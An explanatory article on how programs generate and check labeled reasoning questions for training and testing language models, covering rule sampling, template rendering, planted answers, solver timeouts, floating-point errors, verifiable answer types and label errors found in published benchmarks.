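Reasoning Core also generates the rules. In its planning task, each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before it can be taken, and effects, the facts it changes. The sampler might create one action that requires P, makes Q true and makes P false, and another that requires Q and makes R true. If P is true at the start and the goal is R, the plan is to take the first action and then the second. The next item can have actions with different preconditions and effects. Reasoning Core's game tasks also sample the rules and starting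 position of a game, and a program then searches every possible line of play for the best move.

A single number sets the difficulty of each task. The generator converts it into quantities such as plan length or the number of variables, and randomly rounds up or down where it needs a whole number. For example, a setting that corresponds to 4.3 variables could give four variables in 70% of items and five in the rest. This lets researchers raise the difficulty gradually.

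Lacombe and colleagues argue that variety in the rules matters for training, citing earlier findings that training on one planning domain, such as stacking blocks, doesn't carry over even to small variations. The trade-off is a narrower range of subjects, with 28 families of tasks in their version of the library compared with more than 100 in Reasoning Gym.

Sileo and colleagues later trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on a mixture that included one library or the other. The copy trained with Reasoning Core did better on all four reasoning tests. On a set of algorithmic problems, for example, it scored 45.3% against 40.7%. But the libraries also differ in subject and answer length, so this result doesn't show that varied rules caused the improvement.

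### Rendering

Rendering turns the slot values into text that no solver reads, so a condition missing from the template can go unnoticed.

*Knights, Puzzles, and Hypermodels*, an essay on solving knights-and-knaves puzzles by program, includes a puzzle whose unique solution depends on one condition. A train route visits two stations, one belonging to A and one to B. A says, "Start at my station," and B says, "End at my station." If both are knights, the route runs from A's station to B's, and if both are knaves, it runs the other way. The program includes the condition that at least one of them is a knave, which leaves only the second solution. Without that condition, it finds both. If a generator had the condition in its code but not in its template, the solver would report a unique answer to a puzzle that, as written, has two.

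Unstated conventions cause similar trouble. In another of Papacchini's exercises, A says, "If I am a knight, then so is B." Formal logic treats an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false. If A were a knave, the statement would be true, but knaves can't say anything true, so A must be a knight, and so must B. But a reader who follows everyday English may consider the statement neither true nor false if A is a knave, and so can't rule that case out.

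Python rounds 2.5 to 2 because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, while many people learned at school to round it to 3. Sileo and colleagues found discrepancies between ordinary mathematical notation and Python in their own tasks, and now add a note to the question whenever the two would give different answers.

Paraphrases and translations create more opportunities for error, because every version has to match the same answer program. Cheng and colleagues render some problems in several English versions and in Spanish. A fluent translation can still change the problem. In Spain, for example, "1.500" usually means one thousand five hundred, so a template that keeps the English number format could change a quantity by a factor of a thousand.

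Lacombe and colleagues reduce the risk of mismatches between text and formula by generating both together, using a grammar in which each rule has two outputs. One rule might produce both "everyone who is tall is happy" and the formula ∀x (tall(x) → happy(x)). This keeps the two versions matched as the sentences get longer, but someone still has to pair the English with the right formula. The team acknowledges that mismatches may remain despite solver checks, code audits and human review. Sileo and colleagues' later audit found mismatches in other published libraries.

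Another safeguard is to screen the finished questions. When Cheng and colleagues generated variants of very difficult contest problems, a sanity check removed 3.1% of the candidates it examined for problems such as contradictory conditions or ambiguous wording. They suggest that a language model or a set of simple rules can do the screening, as long as it only rejects questions and never decides the label.

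### Ties and canonical answers

Some clear questions, like the maze mentioned earlier, have several equally good answers. If the destination is four cells to the right and four cells down on an open grid, there are 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 shortest routes. A generator that stores one route and requires an exact match would reject the other 69. It could instead accept any route that works, or ask for the length, which is always 8. (Reasoning Gym's shortest-path question mixes these approaches, asking for a list of directions in one sentence and the length in another.)

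A tie-breaking rule is another solution. If the question asks for the shortest route that comes first in alphabetical order, the only correct answer is four moves down, then four moves right. The rule has to appear in the question, because a model can't follow a rule that exists only in the code.

For training, Sileo and colleagues pick one canonical answer, breaking ties alphabetically where they can. Otherwise, the model would see arbitrary first steps that each require a different continuation. For grading, they execute the model's plan and accept it if it is valid, even if it differs from the stored plan.

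Canonical forms also specify how to write an answer that has only one value. Reasoning Gym requires the prime factors of 656 to be written as 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 41 and shows the format in a worked example with another number. In one geometry item, a point's exact coordinates are 7/23 and −28/23, but the question requires three decimal places, so the label is (0.304, −1.217).

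## How the program finds the correct answer

An answer program can calculate the correct answer directly, search for it, simulate the events in the question, or start with an answer and build a question to fit it. Many generators combine these methods.

| Method | Starts from | Steps | Cost per item | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct evaluation | Slot values | Run a formula, query or program once | Usually milliseconds | The code computes something the question doesn't ask for |
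| Exact search | The conditions a solution must meet | Test or rule out every possibility | Can grow exponentially with size | The solver runs out of time, or the code omits a condition |
| Simulation | A starting state and a list of events | Apply the events in order and read off the answer | Grows with the number of events | The simulator holds facts that the text omits |
| Planting | An answer | Build a question that the answer solves | Usually low | Another answer is just as good, or better |

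### Direct evaluation

The apples generator finds the answer by evaluating the formula a − b. The same method works for anything a program can run. In one task that Sileo and colleagues describe, the generator creates a table and a query in SQL, the standard database language, and the database program DuckDB runs the query to get the correct answer.

Suppose a table records a bonus of 10 for Ana and 20 for Cleo but has no value for Ben, and the question asks for the average bonus. SQL leaves missing values out of an average, so the label is 15. A reader who assumes that Ben's bonus was zero would answer 10. The query runs correctly, but the question has to include a rule for missing bonuses.

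Direct evaluation can produce hard questions because the generator can run code and the model can't. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) presents 400 generators for reinforcement learning, many adapted from programming contests. In these contests, participants write programs that solve a problem for any input. The generator runs one of these programs on a new input, and the model has to work out the output without running code.

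Restricting the problems can also let the program compute the answer with a formula instead of searching for it. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) uses planning problems that split into independent clearing and stacking phases, so a formula gives the length of the shortest plan. The formula may be wrong for problems that don't split this way.

Sileo and colleagues found a mismatch between the code and the question in SynLogic, a library of logic puzzle generators. In one of its number puzzles, dividing the numbers in a group of cells must give a stated result. The code drops remainders, so 3 and 2 produce the target 1, although neither 3 ÷ 2 nor 2 ÷ 3 equals 1.

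### Exact search

Many problems have no convenient formula for the answer. For these, the answer program can pass the conditions to a solver, a general-purpose program that either finds values satisfying all of them or proves that none exist. A satisfiability (SAT) solver, for example, takes a logical formula made of clauses such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true" and looks for true and false values that satisfy every clause. Thirty variables have more than a billion combinations. Solvers rule out most of them in large groups, but no known method is fast on every logical formula.

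A planning solver can look at every situation reachable in one action, then in two, and so on. The first time it reaches the goal, it has found a shortest plan. If the question asks for the best solution, the solver must also rule out anything better. *MM-OptBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 780 generated problems about routes, schedules and similar decisions, each kept only after an exact method proved the stored answer optimal.

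A solver can also list every solution, as *BeyondBench* (2025) does for Sudoku and for N-Queens, the puzzle of placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. This matters because a puzzle can have many correct answers. N-Queens, for example, has 92 solutions for eight queens on a standard board.

The solver uses only the conditions in the code, so a correct solver can return a wrong label if the code misstates the problem. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write programs that translate problems for Google's CP-SAT solver. GPT-5.3-Codex's programs gave wrong answers to 214 of 2,565 problem instances, and 188 of those answers broke the original problem's conditions. The team attributes such errors to the translation, since the solver itself is sound.

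Extra conditions meant to speed up a search can cause errors. If two delivery vans are identical, a solver can save time by assuming van 1 makes the first delivery. But if the vans differ and only van 2 is large enough for that delivery, the assumption removes every valid plan. Wang and colleagues examined one shortcut of this kind, which is valid only when values are interchangeable. On 33–46% of the problems where a model used it, the resulting program was less accurate than one written without a request for speed.

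### Timeouts and discarded items

A search with a time limit can find a solution, prove that none exists, or time out without a result. A program that treats a timeout as "no solution" will mislabel some solvable problems. Discarding the problems that time out avoids this mistake but can remove many problems from the benchmark.

Wang and colleagues started with 4,577 instances and dropped the 2,012 (44%) that their reference solver couldn't settle in 256 seconds. The dropped instances were probably larger on average, because the generators made instances of increasing size. The best combination of model and method solved 72% of the remaining instances. On the full set, its score could be from 40%, if it failed on every dropped instance, to 84%, if it solved them all.

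Even if the solver never times out, the mix of labels may not be useful. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) points out that random formulas with few clauses per variable are nearly all satisfiable, while those with many are nearly all unsatisfiable. A model that always gives the same answer can therefore score well. The models in that study tended to answer "satisfiable" whatever the formula.

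*SATBench* (2025), a set of story puzzles generated from such formulas, reports accuracy separately for satisfiable and unsatisfiable puzzles. On puzzles of medium difficulty, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, correctly answered 59.5% of the satisfiable ones and 14.8% of the unsatisfiable ones. At those rates, it would score 55% on a test with 90% satisfiable puzzles and 19% on a test with 10%. The overall score therefore means little unless the generator controls the proportion of satisfiable puzzles.

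### Simulation

If a question tells a story, the program can keep a record of the situation and update it after each event, as the bAbI generator does for people and objects such as footballs. This is fast because each event usually changes only a few facts.

For questions about beliefs, the simulator stores an object's real location separately from where each person believes it is. An event changes the beliefs only of people who see it or hear about it. For example, if Mia puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and Tom then moves them to a bag, the simulator records that the keys are in the bag but that Mia believes they are in the drawer. Sileo and colleagues built a generator of this type that also includes lies, failed messages and beliefs about other people's beliefs.

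The simulator often stores details that the text omits. In a SynLogic task, the text gives the size and material of some replacement objects, but the program also assigns each one a color and a smell that the text doesn't mention. The question may then be about the color. The label matches the simulator's records, but the only answer a reader could justify is "unknown".

A solver that works only from the facts in the text can detect when they allow more than one answer. For example, a story might say that a robot moved two squares to the right but leave out where it started. The simulator has one final position, but a solver given only the text would find several possible ones. In the grid task that Sileo and colleagues describe, a solver checks that the stated facts allow only one answer before the generator produces the question.

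### Planting the answer

Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, used planted answers to train a neural network to integrate functions. Integration is hard to automate. One standard algorithm takes more than 100 pages to describe completely, and some short expressions, such as e^(x²), have no integral that can be written with the usual functions. Differentiation, the reverse operation, follows simple rules and always works.

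The generator therefore picks a random function, differentiates it and asks for the integral of the result. If it picks x sin x, the derivative is sin x + x cos x. The question is to integrate sin x + x cos x, and the label is x sin x. (Adding any constant gives another correct answer.)

Lample and Charton also built a forward generator, which picks a random function and uses SymPy, a free algebra program, to integrate it. The generator discards any function that SymPy can't integrate. Such a generator must also check that the software has done the integration, since one Reasoning Gym task can store an unevaluated integral as its label. SymPy could integrate only 30% of the test functions from the backward generator. The commercial program Mathematica, with 30 seconds per function, integrated 84% of a sample of 500. Planting gave them correct answers to questions that neither program could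 solve.

### Competing answers

Planting an answer proves that the question has at least one solution, but not that the solution is unique or the best one. Suppose a generator picks 3 and 5 from the set {3, 5, 8} and adds them to get a target of 8. The subset {8} has the same sum, so whether the planted label is correct depends on the question.

| Question | Label from the planted subset | Correct answer |
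|---|---|---|
| Can numbers from the set add up to 8? | Yes | Yes |
| Which numbers add up to 8? | {3, 5} | {3, 5} or {8} |
| What is the fewest numbers needed to reach 8? | 2 | 1 |
| How many subsets add up to 8? | 1 | 2 |

In larger sets, competing answers (other subsets with the same sum) are almost certain. Twenty whole numbers from 1 to 100 have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, but every sum lies between 0 and 2,000. At most 2,001 subsets can have a unique sum, so at least 99.8% of subsets share their sum with another.

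As with mazes and knights-and-knaves puzzles, the generator can accept any valid answer or reject items that have more than one. It can also choose numbers that allow only one answer. If each number is larger than all the smaller ones combined, as in {3, 5, 9, 18}, every subset has a different sum. But this makes the puzzle easy. To reach 23, the solver must take 18, because the other numbers add up to only 17, and the remaining 5 is then obvious.

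Zeng and colleagues make Sudoku puzzles by filling in a grid and hiding some cells, and their response checker accepts any solution that follows the rules.

Some published generators don't check whether an answer other than the intended one is correct. A Reasoning Gym task asks how many rectangles appear in a drawing made of text characters. The label is the number of rectangles the program drew, but overlapping rectangles can form additional ones that it doesn't count. Another task plants a capturing move in the board game Go, then adds a random stone without checking whether the move still captures anything.

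### Questions the author can't solve

Because the generator starts with the answer, nobody needs a method for solving the question. For example, a program can multiply two large prime numbers and present the product as a number to factor. The factors are unique apart from their order, and the program's author may have no practical way to find them from the product alone.

In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) planted answers to the problem of finding a Lyapunov function, which has no known general method of solution. Like energy, a Lyapunov function is lowest at a system's resting point and never increases as the system moves, so finding one proves that the system is stable.

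Suppose the planted function is V = x² + y². The generator needs equations of motion that never increase V. Moving straight downhill on V gives x′ = −2x and y′ = −2y, where x′ and y′ are the rates at which x and y change. Sideways motion doesn't affect V, so the generator can add some, for example:

x′ = −2x + y  
y′ = −x − 2y

V then changes at the rate 2x·x′ + 2y·y′ = −4x² − 4y², which is never positive. Without the sideways motion, a solver could recover V by integrating the equations, which would make the question much easier than intended.

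The wording of a question can also reveal a planted answer. If a generator builds a polynomial from the roots 3, 5 and 7 and prints (X − 3)(X − 5)(X − 7), a model can read off the roots. The expanded form, X³ − 15X² + 71X − 105, does not show them directly.

An existing search tool solved only 15% of the planted polynomial systems. As a safeguard, Alfarano and colleagues ran two checking programs on planted functions. With a ten-minute limit, one timed out on 17.4% of them and the other on 10.4%, but neither found an incorrect function. A generator that kept only the functions confirmed by these checks would have discarded many correct ones.

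Some developers still make sure that a solver can solve their planted problems. *ASP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for turning written problems into logic programs, plants solutions in many of its hard problems but limits the solver's running time to about 20 seconds.

### How planting skews the questions

Questions built from random answers can differ greatly from random questions. In the integration data, the backward generator, which starts from a random answer, produced questions averaging 70 symbols and answers averaging 21, compared with 19 and 50 for the forward generator, which starts from a random question. The backward generator is very unlikely to produce the integral of x³ sin x as a question, because it would first have to generate −x³ cos x + 3x² sin x + 6x cos x − 6 sin x at random.

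Lample and Charton trained one network on each type of data and counted a question as solved if any of 50 attempts was correct. The network trained on backward data solved 99.7% of new backward questions but only 27.5% of forward ones. The network trained on forward data solved 96.2% of forward questions and 17.2% of backward ones. A score near 100% on either test would be weak evidence of general skill at integration.

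They partly fixed this with a third generator based on integration by parts, which uses a known integral to work out a related one. Adding its questions to the backward training data raised the score on forward questions to 56.1%. But *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions* (2024) reports that all three generators produce many similar functions. For Lyapunov functions, adding just 300 forward examples to a million planted ones raised accuracy on one forward test from 35% to 89%.

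Planting can also leave statistical clues to the solution. To plant a solution in a SAT formula with three parts per clause, the generator chooses a value for every variable and rejects any random clause that those values don't satisfy. Each part of a clause either agrees or disagrees with the planted values, so there are eight combinations. The generator rejects only the one in which all three parts disagree. In the other seven, 12 of the 21 parts agree, so a mention of a variable matches its planted value 57% of the time. According to *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (2013), this bias makes these formulas easy to solve.

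Achlioptas, Jia and Moore remove the clue in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments* by also rejecting clauses in which all three parts agree with the planted solution. That leaves 9 agreements in 18 parts, or half. Four leading solvers found these formulas about as hard as ordinary random formulas, and much harder than those with a single planted solution. However, reversing every planted value now gives a second solution, so the answer is never unique.

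The size of the skew depends on the problem. *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2009) shows that planting a solution in some random problems, including graph coloring, leaves many of their properties unchanged. *Hiding solutions in model RB* (2021) finds that planted problems in another family are almost as hard as unplanted ones.

*It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proves a limit on generating labeled questions for NP-hard yes-or-no problems, such as satisfiability. An efficient generator, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, never produces some of the questions, and those it does produce come from an easier problem.

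The proof assumes that NP ≠ coNP, a widely believed but unproven conjecture, which implies that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof of unsatisfiability. If an efficient generator could produce every unsatisfiable formula with its label, the random choices behind each formula would serve as a short proof, because anyone could repeat them and get the same formula and label. The easier problem can still be very hard, however. Factoring large numbers, for example, belongs to the same class.

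Yehuda and colleagues also tested the effect on the database problem of deciding whether one query's results always include another's. They labeled a small set of questions with a theorem prover and rewrote each one 99 times in ways that preserved the label. A neural network trained on these questions answered 94.2% of new ones made the same way correctly. Its accuracy fell on a complete set of 537 million pairs of small queries, and fell further on a set of large ones. The large queries may have been harder, but size can't explain the drop on the small ones.

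### Numerical precision

Computers usually store decimals as floating-point numbers, which are binary approximations. In Python, 0.29 × 100 gives 28.999999999999996. If a question asks how many whole cents there are in $0.29, and the program multiplies by 100 and drops everything after the decimal point, the label will be 28 instead of 29.

Exact rational arithmetic avoids rounding errors by storing 0.29 as the fraction 29/100. Sileo and colleagues use it for geometry, where a tiny error can reverse an answer. The points (0, 0), (1, 3) and (0.1, 0.3) lie on one line because 1 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.1 = 0. Floating-point arithmetic gives about −5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so a program that tests for exactly zero would wrongly report that the points aren't on one line. Exact fractions are slower, since their numerators and denominators can grow with every step, and they can't represent irrational numbers such as √2.

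If approximation is unavoidable, the generator can reject questions whose possible answers are too close to compare reliably. Suppose a question asks which of two columns in a table is more strongly correlated with sales, and each computed correlation could be off by as much as ε. If the computed values differ by more than 2ε, the errors can't change which is larger. The margin should be wider if a model answering the question might round its intermediate results. The table statistics task by Sileo and colleagues uses such margins. Margins make the labels more reliable, but they also remove the questions that require the most careful calculation.

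### Changes in solver versions

If several routes in a delivery problem tie for the lowest cost, an updated solver may choose a different one. That would change the label if it gives the route, but not if it gives only the lowest cost.

Software and hardware also affect which problems finish within a time limit, so Wang and colleagues report the exact versions of their solver software and ran each experiment on a single machine with fixed processor settings. A developer can also limit the number of search steps rather than the time, which makes the cutoff independent of the computer's speed but not of the solver's version.

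## Which problems a program can check

What a program has to do to check a response depends on the kind of question. Suppose a school has to schedule five exams: art, biology, chemistry, drama and English. Two exams clash if at least one student takes both, and exams that clash can't share a time slot. Each exam clashes with the next one on the list, and English also clashes with art, so the clashes form a loop. Each task in the table needs a different kind of check.

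| Task | What the program checks | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Count the pairs of exams that clash | A single value | One comparison, once the label exists |
| Make a timetable with three slots | A witness | One comparison per clashing pair |
| Find the fewest slots that work | An optimum | The witness check, plus proof that fewer slots fail |
| Show that two slots aren't enough | A claim that no solution exists | Low with a short certificate, otherwise possibly a full search |
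| Prove that three slots are enough whenever no exam clashes with more than two others | A formal proof | Grows with the length of the proof |
| Write a program that makes a timetable for any list of exams | Code, on a sample of inputs | One run per test |
| Explain the timetable in at most 100 words | A surface constraint on text | One count |

### Single values and witnesses

There are five clashing pairs, so the response checker only has to compare the model's number with 5. Similarly, in the sorting task by Zeng and colleagues, a sorting program produces the label, and the checker compares the model's list with it.

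Comparing an answer with the label takes little computation, but producing the label may take a lot. If the question is how many three-slot timetables exist for five exams, a program can try all 3⁵ = 243 ways of assigning the exams to slots and find that 30 work. With 100 exams, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ assignments, too many to try. As with logical formulas, no known method is fast in every case.

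If the task is to produce one exam timetable, the program doesn't need a stored answer. The timetable is a witness, a solution the program can check directly. The checker confirms that clashing exams are in different slots, that every exam appears exactly once, and that there are no more than three slots. If it didn't check that every exam appears, a model could pass by leaving one out. Even with 100 exams, there are at most 4,950 pairs to compare. Plans and constructions can be checked in the same way. The checker carries out each action of a plan in turn, or tests a proposed object for each required property.

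Some of Zeng and colleagues' generators rely on this difference and contain no solver. One produces a network of one-way links in which the model must find a Hamiltonian path, which is a route that visits every point exactly once. The checker only has to follow the proposed route and mark off each point.

### Finding, checking and ruling out

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Can these 100 exams fit into three slots?" is an example, because a working timetable proves that they can. As *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out, anyone with a checker can find a solution by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the difficulty is how much computation the search takes. The P versus NP problem, which is still open, is whether a fast method exists for every question in NP.

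A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof. "Can the exams fit into two slots?" is in both NP and co-NP. A working timetable proves a "yes". If the answer is no, the clashes must include a loop with an odd number of exams, like the loop of five in the example. If art takes slot 1, biology must take slot 2, chemistry slot 1 and drama slot 2. English then clashes with drama in slot 2 and with art in slot 1. The loop is a certificate that two slots can't work, and a program can check it in five steps.

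For three slots, no known type of short certificate covers every impossible case. None exists if NP and co-NP differ, an assumption Yehuda and colleagues made in their proof about generators.

When a model answers "impossible", the answer contains nothing to test, so the generator has to settle the question itself, usually with an exhaustive search. Many SAT solvers can log their deductions so that a simpler program can recheck them, but the log can be very large. A generator can also plant an obstacle, such as four exams that all clash with one another and so cannot fit into three time slots. But a model may then learn to look for groups of four and ignore the rest of the problem.

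Proving that an answer is optimal requires both kinds of evidence. For the five exams, a three-slot timetable shows that three slots are enough, and the odd loop shows that two aren't. For 100 exams, a program can quickly confirm that a proposed timetable works, but it may need a very long search to confirm that no timetable uses fewer slots.

Checking an answer is sometimes harder than producing one. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) contrasts Sudoku with computer security, where writing a program may be fairly easy but showing that it has no vulnerabilities can take a full audit. Showing this means ruling out every possible attack, although a single successful attack is enough to prove that a vulnerability exists.

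*Hard2Verify* (2025) examines whether language models also find checking easier. Three models wrote solutions to difficult, open-ended mathematics problems and then judged each step of their own solutions. On most problems, their judgments matched those of human graders more often than their steps were correct. But a model that approved every step would match the graders exactly as often as its steps were correct, so the result shows only that the models did better than they would have by approving every step.

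### Formal proofs

A proof assistant such as Lean checks a proof one step at a time, so the computation required depends on the proof's size, not on how hard it was to find. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64 threads.

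Proof checkers are programs and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a 2026 spike in bugs discovered in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof, and in other Lean checkers. Lean users already recommended running several checkers, since two of them are unlikely to have the same bug. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

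None of these checkers can check whether the formal statement means the same as the English one. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) includes a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, namely that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. It fails because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

If a mistake makes a Lean statement impossible to prove, it will eventually come to light because nobody can prove the statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a valid proof of it. Lean code that accompanies a paper can also prove a different result from the one in the paper. Of 290 OpenAI mathematics papers that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

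The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) covers the statement separately from the proof. Experts had already vetted the definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. A generator of theorem-proving items needs the same assurance about the statement it produces on every draw, including draws where a slot value is zero.

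### Code and its tests

A program has to work on every valid input, but tests try only some of them. Suppose a model has to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, and its function says yes to every multiple of 4. The function is right for every year from 1901 to 2099 but wrong for 1900 and 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. It gets three years wrong in every 400-year cycle. If a test suite consists of n years drawn at random from whole cycles, the function passes with probability

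(1 − 3/400)ⁿ,

which is 94% for 8 tests and 2.3% for 500.

Both sizes are realistic. In *CODE2BENCH*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report an average of about 8 tests per task in HumanEval, an older programming benchmark, and use about 500 per task in their own. They take functions from public code repositories, ask models to write equivalent ones and compare the outputs. The test inputs are random but deliberately include boundary cases, such as zeros and empty lists. They keep a task only if its tests reach every branch of the original function, meaning both outcomes of each "if". If the original leap-year function handles century years in a separate branch, at least one test must use such a year.

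However, tests that reach every branch of the original function may miss branches in the model's function. The model might add a wrong exception for a single year that no test uses. The original function also determines which outputs count as correct, so a bug in it can make the labels wrong. Comparing outputs also fails on tasks with several correct outputs, such as making a timetable.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes code tests as one-sided checks. Failing a test is strong evidence that the code is wrong, while passing shows only that the tests found no fault.

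A formal proof can cover every input, but it shows only that the code meets its specification, the formal list of requirements. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that should return the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*, but whose specification requires only that the result be at least *a*. A function that always returns *a* would meet this specification but be wrong whenever *b* is larger.

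Experts make such mistakes too. An earlier analysis found that 10% of the expert-written specifications in one collection were wrong, and the *VeriEquivBench* review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%. *VeriEquivBench* proposes also proving that the specification allows no output other than the one the code returns. This check exposes the weak requirement in the example, but it would also reject a correct specification for timetables, which has to allow many outputs. The code and the specification can also match each other but not what the user wanted, so the benchmark translates the specification back into English and a language model compares it with the original request.

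### Word limits and other surface constraints

A program can count words or detect a forbidden letter almost instantly if the rule is precise. For example, "well-known" is one word if the program splits text only at spaces, and two if it also splits at hyphens.

These checks show very little about the text. The word "exam" repeated 80 times meets the 100-word limit for explaining the timetable. Requiring the explanation to mention all five subjects would rule out that response, but a bare list of the subjects would still pass.

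### Arguments under fixed rules

Many everyday arguments are defeasible, meaning new information can overturn a reasonable conclusion. No program can decide in general whether such an argument is good. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) makes a version of the problem checkable by adopting ASPIC+, a formal system for representing arguments. Each item is built from premises, strict rules (which have no exceptions), defeasible rules (which have exceptions), and preferences between them. A program called an argumentation engine determines which arguments defeat others and classifies each claim as justified, overruled or undecided.

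ArgGYM has twelve kinds of task and 1,440 fixed items, and its generators can produce more. In six of the tasks, the model analyzes a set of arguments or translates a description into formal rules. It might have to list the claims that change status after an update, for example. In the other six, it adds statements to bring about a result, such as overturning a justified claim. The engine then recomputes the statuses with the new statements included, so the model doesn't have to match a stored answer. (A second, independently written engine agreed with the stored statuses.)

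When an item's answer could depend on the strength of arguments, the item specifies how to compare them, and the choice of method can reverse the answer. Suppose a camera outside an office films a car that looks like Ana's. By one rule, such a car is probably Ana's, and by another, Ana is usually where her car is. But a colleague says that Ana wasn't there. The rule that Ana is near her car is the strongest, followed by the rule for trusting the colleague and then the rule for identifying the car.

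Under the "last-link" principle, only the final step of each argument counts. The strongest rule outranks the colleague's word, so the claim that Ana was at the office is justified. The "weakest-link" principle takes every step into account. In the "elitist" setting, where one weak step is enough to make an argument weaker, the colleague's word outranks the argument for the claim, and the claim is overruled.

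Each label is correct under its own principle. The engine can't determine which principle a court should follow, or whether the rule about the car was sensible. ArgGYM therefore tests whether a model applies ASPIC+ correctly. People can disagree about how well ASPIC+ represents good reasoning.

Some items have no solution of the requested type. One task involves "stable" groups of arguments, in which no member defeats another and at least one member defeats each argument outside the group. If A defeats B, B defeats C and C defeats A, no group is stable. With three arguments, a program can confirm this by testing all eight possible groups.

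The tasks that require new statements also involve an optimum, because an answer fails if it uses more than twice the recorded minimum number of statements. Proving the true minimum would require ruling out every shorter legal answer, so the generator proves only that the recorded number is the minimum within a limited set of candidates. A model can therefore find a shorter answer, which gets full credit.

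This length limit affects which answers count as correct. Two of the tasks use the same arguments and goals, but the second also lets the model add strict rules, which can lower the recorded minimum. If the minimum falls from two statements to one, a three-statement answer that passes the first task fails the second. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model tested, completed 86.7% of items in the first task but only 60.0% in the second, despite having more options there, while some weaker models did better on the second.

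### Hidden values and real documents

A program can create a question about a picture by drawing the picture from values it already has. It gets the answer from those values, so it doesn't have to interpret the picture, which programs can't always do reliably. *TRON* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in 520 generators of visual questions about charts, shapes, puzzles and similar subjects. In the simplest geometry task, the generator chooses two angles of a triangle, such as 55° and 70°, and subtracts them from 180° to get the third, 55°. It then draws the triangle with the third angle marked "x" and picks a wording for the question.

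As with text templates, the label is certain to be correct only for the hidden values. If a generator placed one cube entirely behind another, its count would include a cube that nobody could see. Yang and colleagues attempted to generate 8,320 sample items and tested whether the images had visible content and whether the checker accepted the right answer and rejected a wrong one. They gave 502 generators the top grade and rewrote the other 18. These tests don't show that a person could work out each answer from the picture. During training, the team alters 30% of the images, for example by blurring or slightly rotating them, which could make a small label in the picture illegible without changing the answer.

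MedCalc-Bench, a medical benchmark, works in the opposite direction and extracts the values from existing documents. Models read a patient's notes and compute a medical score, such as the risk of bleeding. To produce the labels, the developers had GPT-3.5 match notes to 55 medical calculators and GPT-4 extract the necessary values, and Python scripts then computed the scores. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, found errors at each stage:

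- GPT-4 apparently confused hemoglobin with albumin, two different blood measurements, and extracted a physiologically impossible value.
- The script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one value twice.
- One question asked for a sodium correction intended for patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low, so the question had no valid answer.

To estimate how common such errors were, Ye and colleagues had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute the 1,047 test labels using web search and code. The copies' answers were close enough to give a new label for 887 items. The new label differed from the original by more than 5% on 220 of these, and the copies labeled 66 questions unanswerable. Together, these make up 27% of the test set.

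Five copies of one model can all make the same mistake, so doctors computed the scores for 50 of the most disputed items. Their answers agreed with the new labels on 37 items and with the original labels on 10. Only one doctor worked on each item, and the agreement rates for these disputed items don't apply to the whole benchmark. Errors in the original labels lowered leading models' measured accuracy by an estimated 16 to 23 percentage points, which affects comparisons with other benchmarks.

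A generator could avoid extraction errors by drawing the patient's values first, computing the score and then writing the notes. It could also draw only patients for whom the score makes sense. But a wrong formula would still produce wrong labels, and the invented notes would lack some of the difficulties of real ones, such as conflicting measurements, unless the author included them.

### What stays outside

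Some tasks have no hidden values from which to compute a label. A short story can meet every stated condition and still be dull, and readers may disagree about whether it is dull. A program can't judge whether a prison sentence was fair unless someone chooses how much weight each consideration deserves. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), a survey of training environments, contrasts mathematics and programming with creative writing and healthcare, where difficult tasks are easy to propose but checking a response may require expertise or subjective judgment.

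Facts about the world can change after a program stores them. The stored name of a company's director, for example, becomes wrong when someone else takes over. Official records can also conflict, as they did over the severity of a software flaw in one of the cybersecurity benchmarks.

Many of these tasks still have parts that a program can check. If a model summarizes a news article, code can measure the summary's length and confirm that every quotation appears in the original. Some research questions also have answers that are easy to check. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits* describes a search for a video game that fits several clues, including its release year. Finding the game may take a long search, but checking a proposed game takes only a few lookups, assuming the websites are right.

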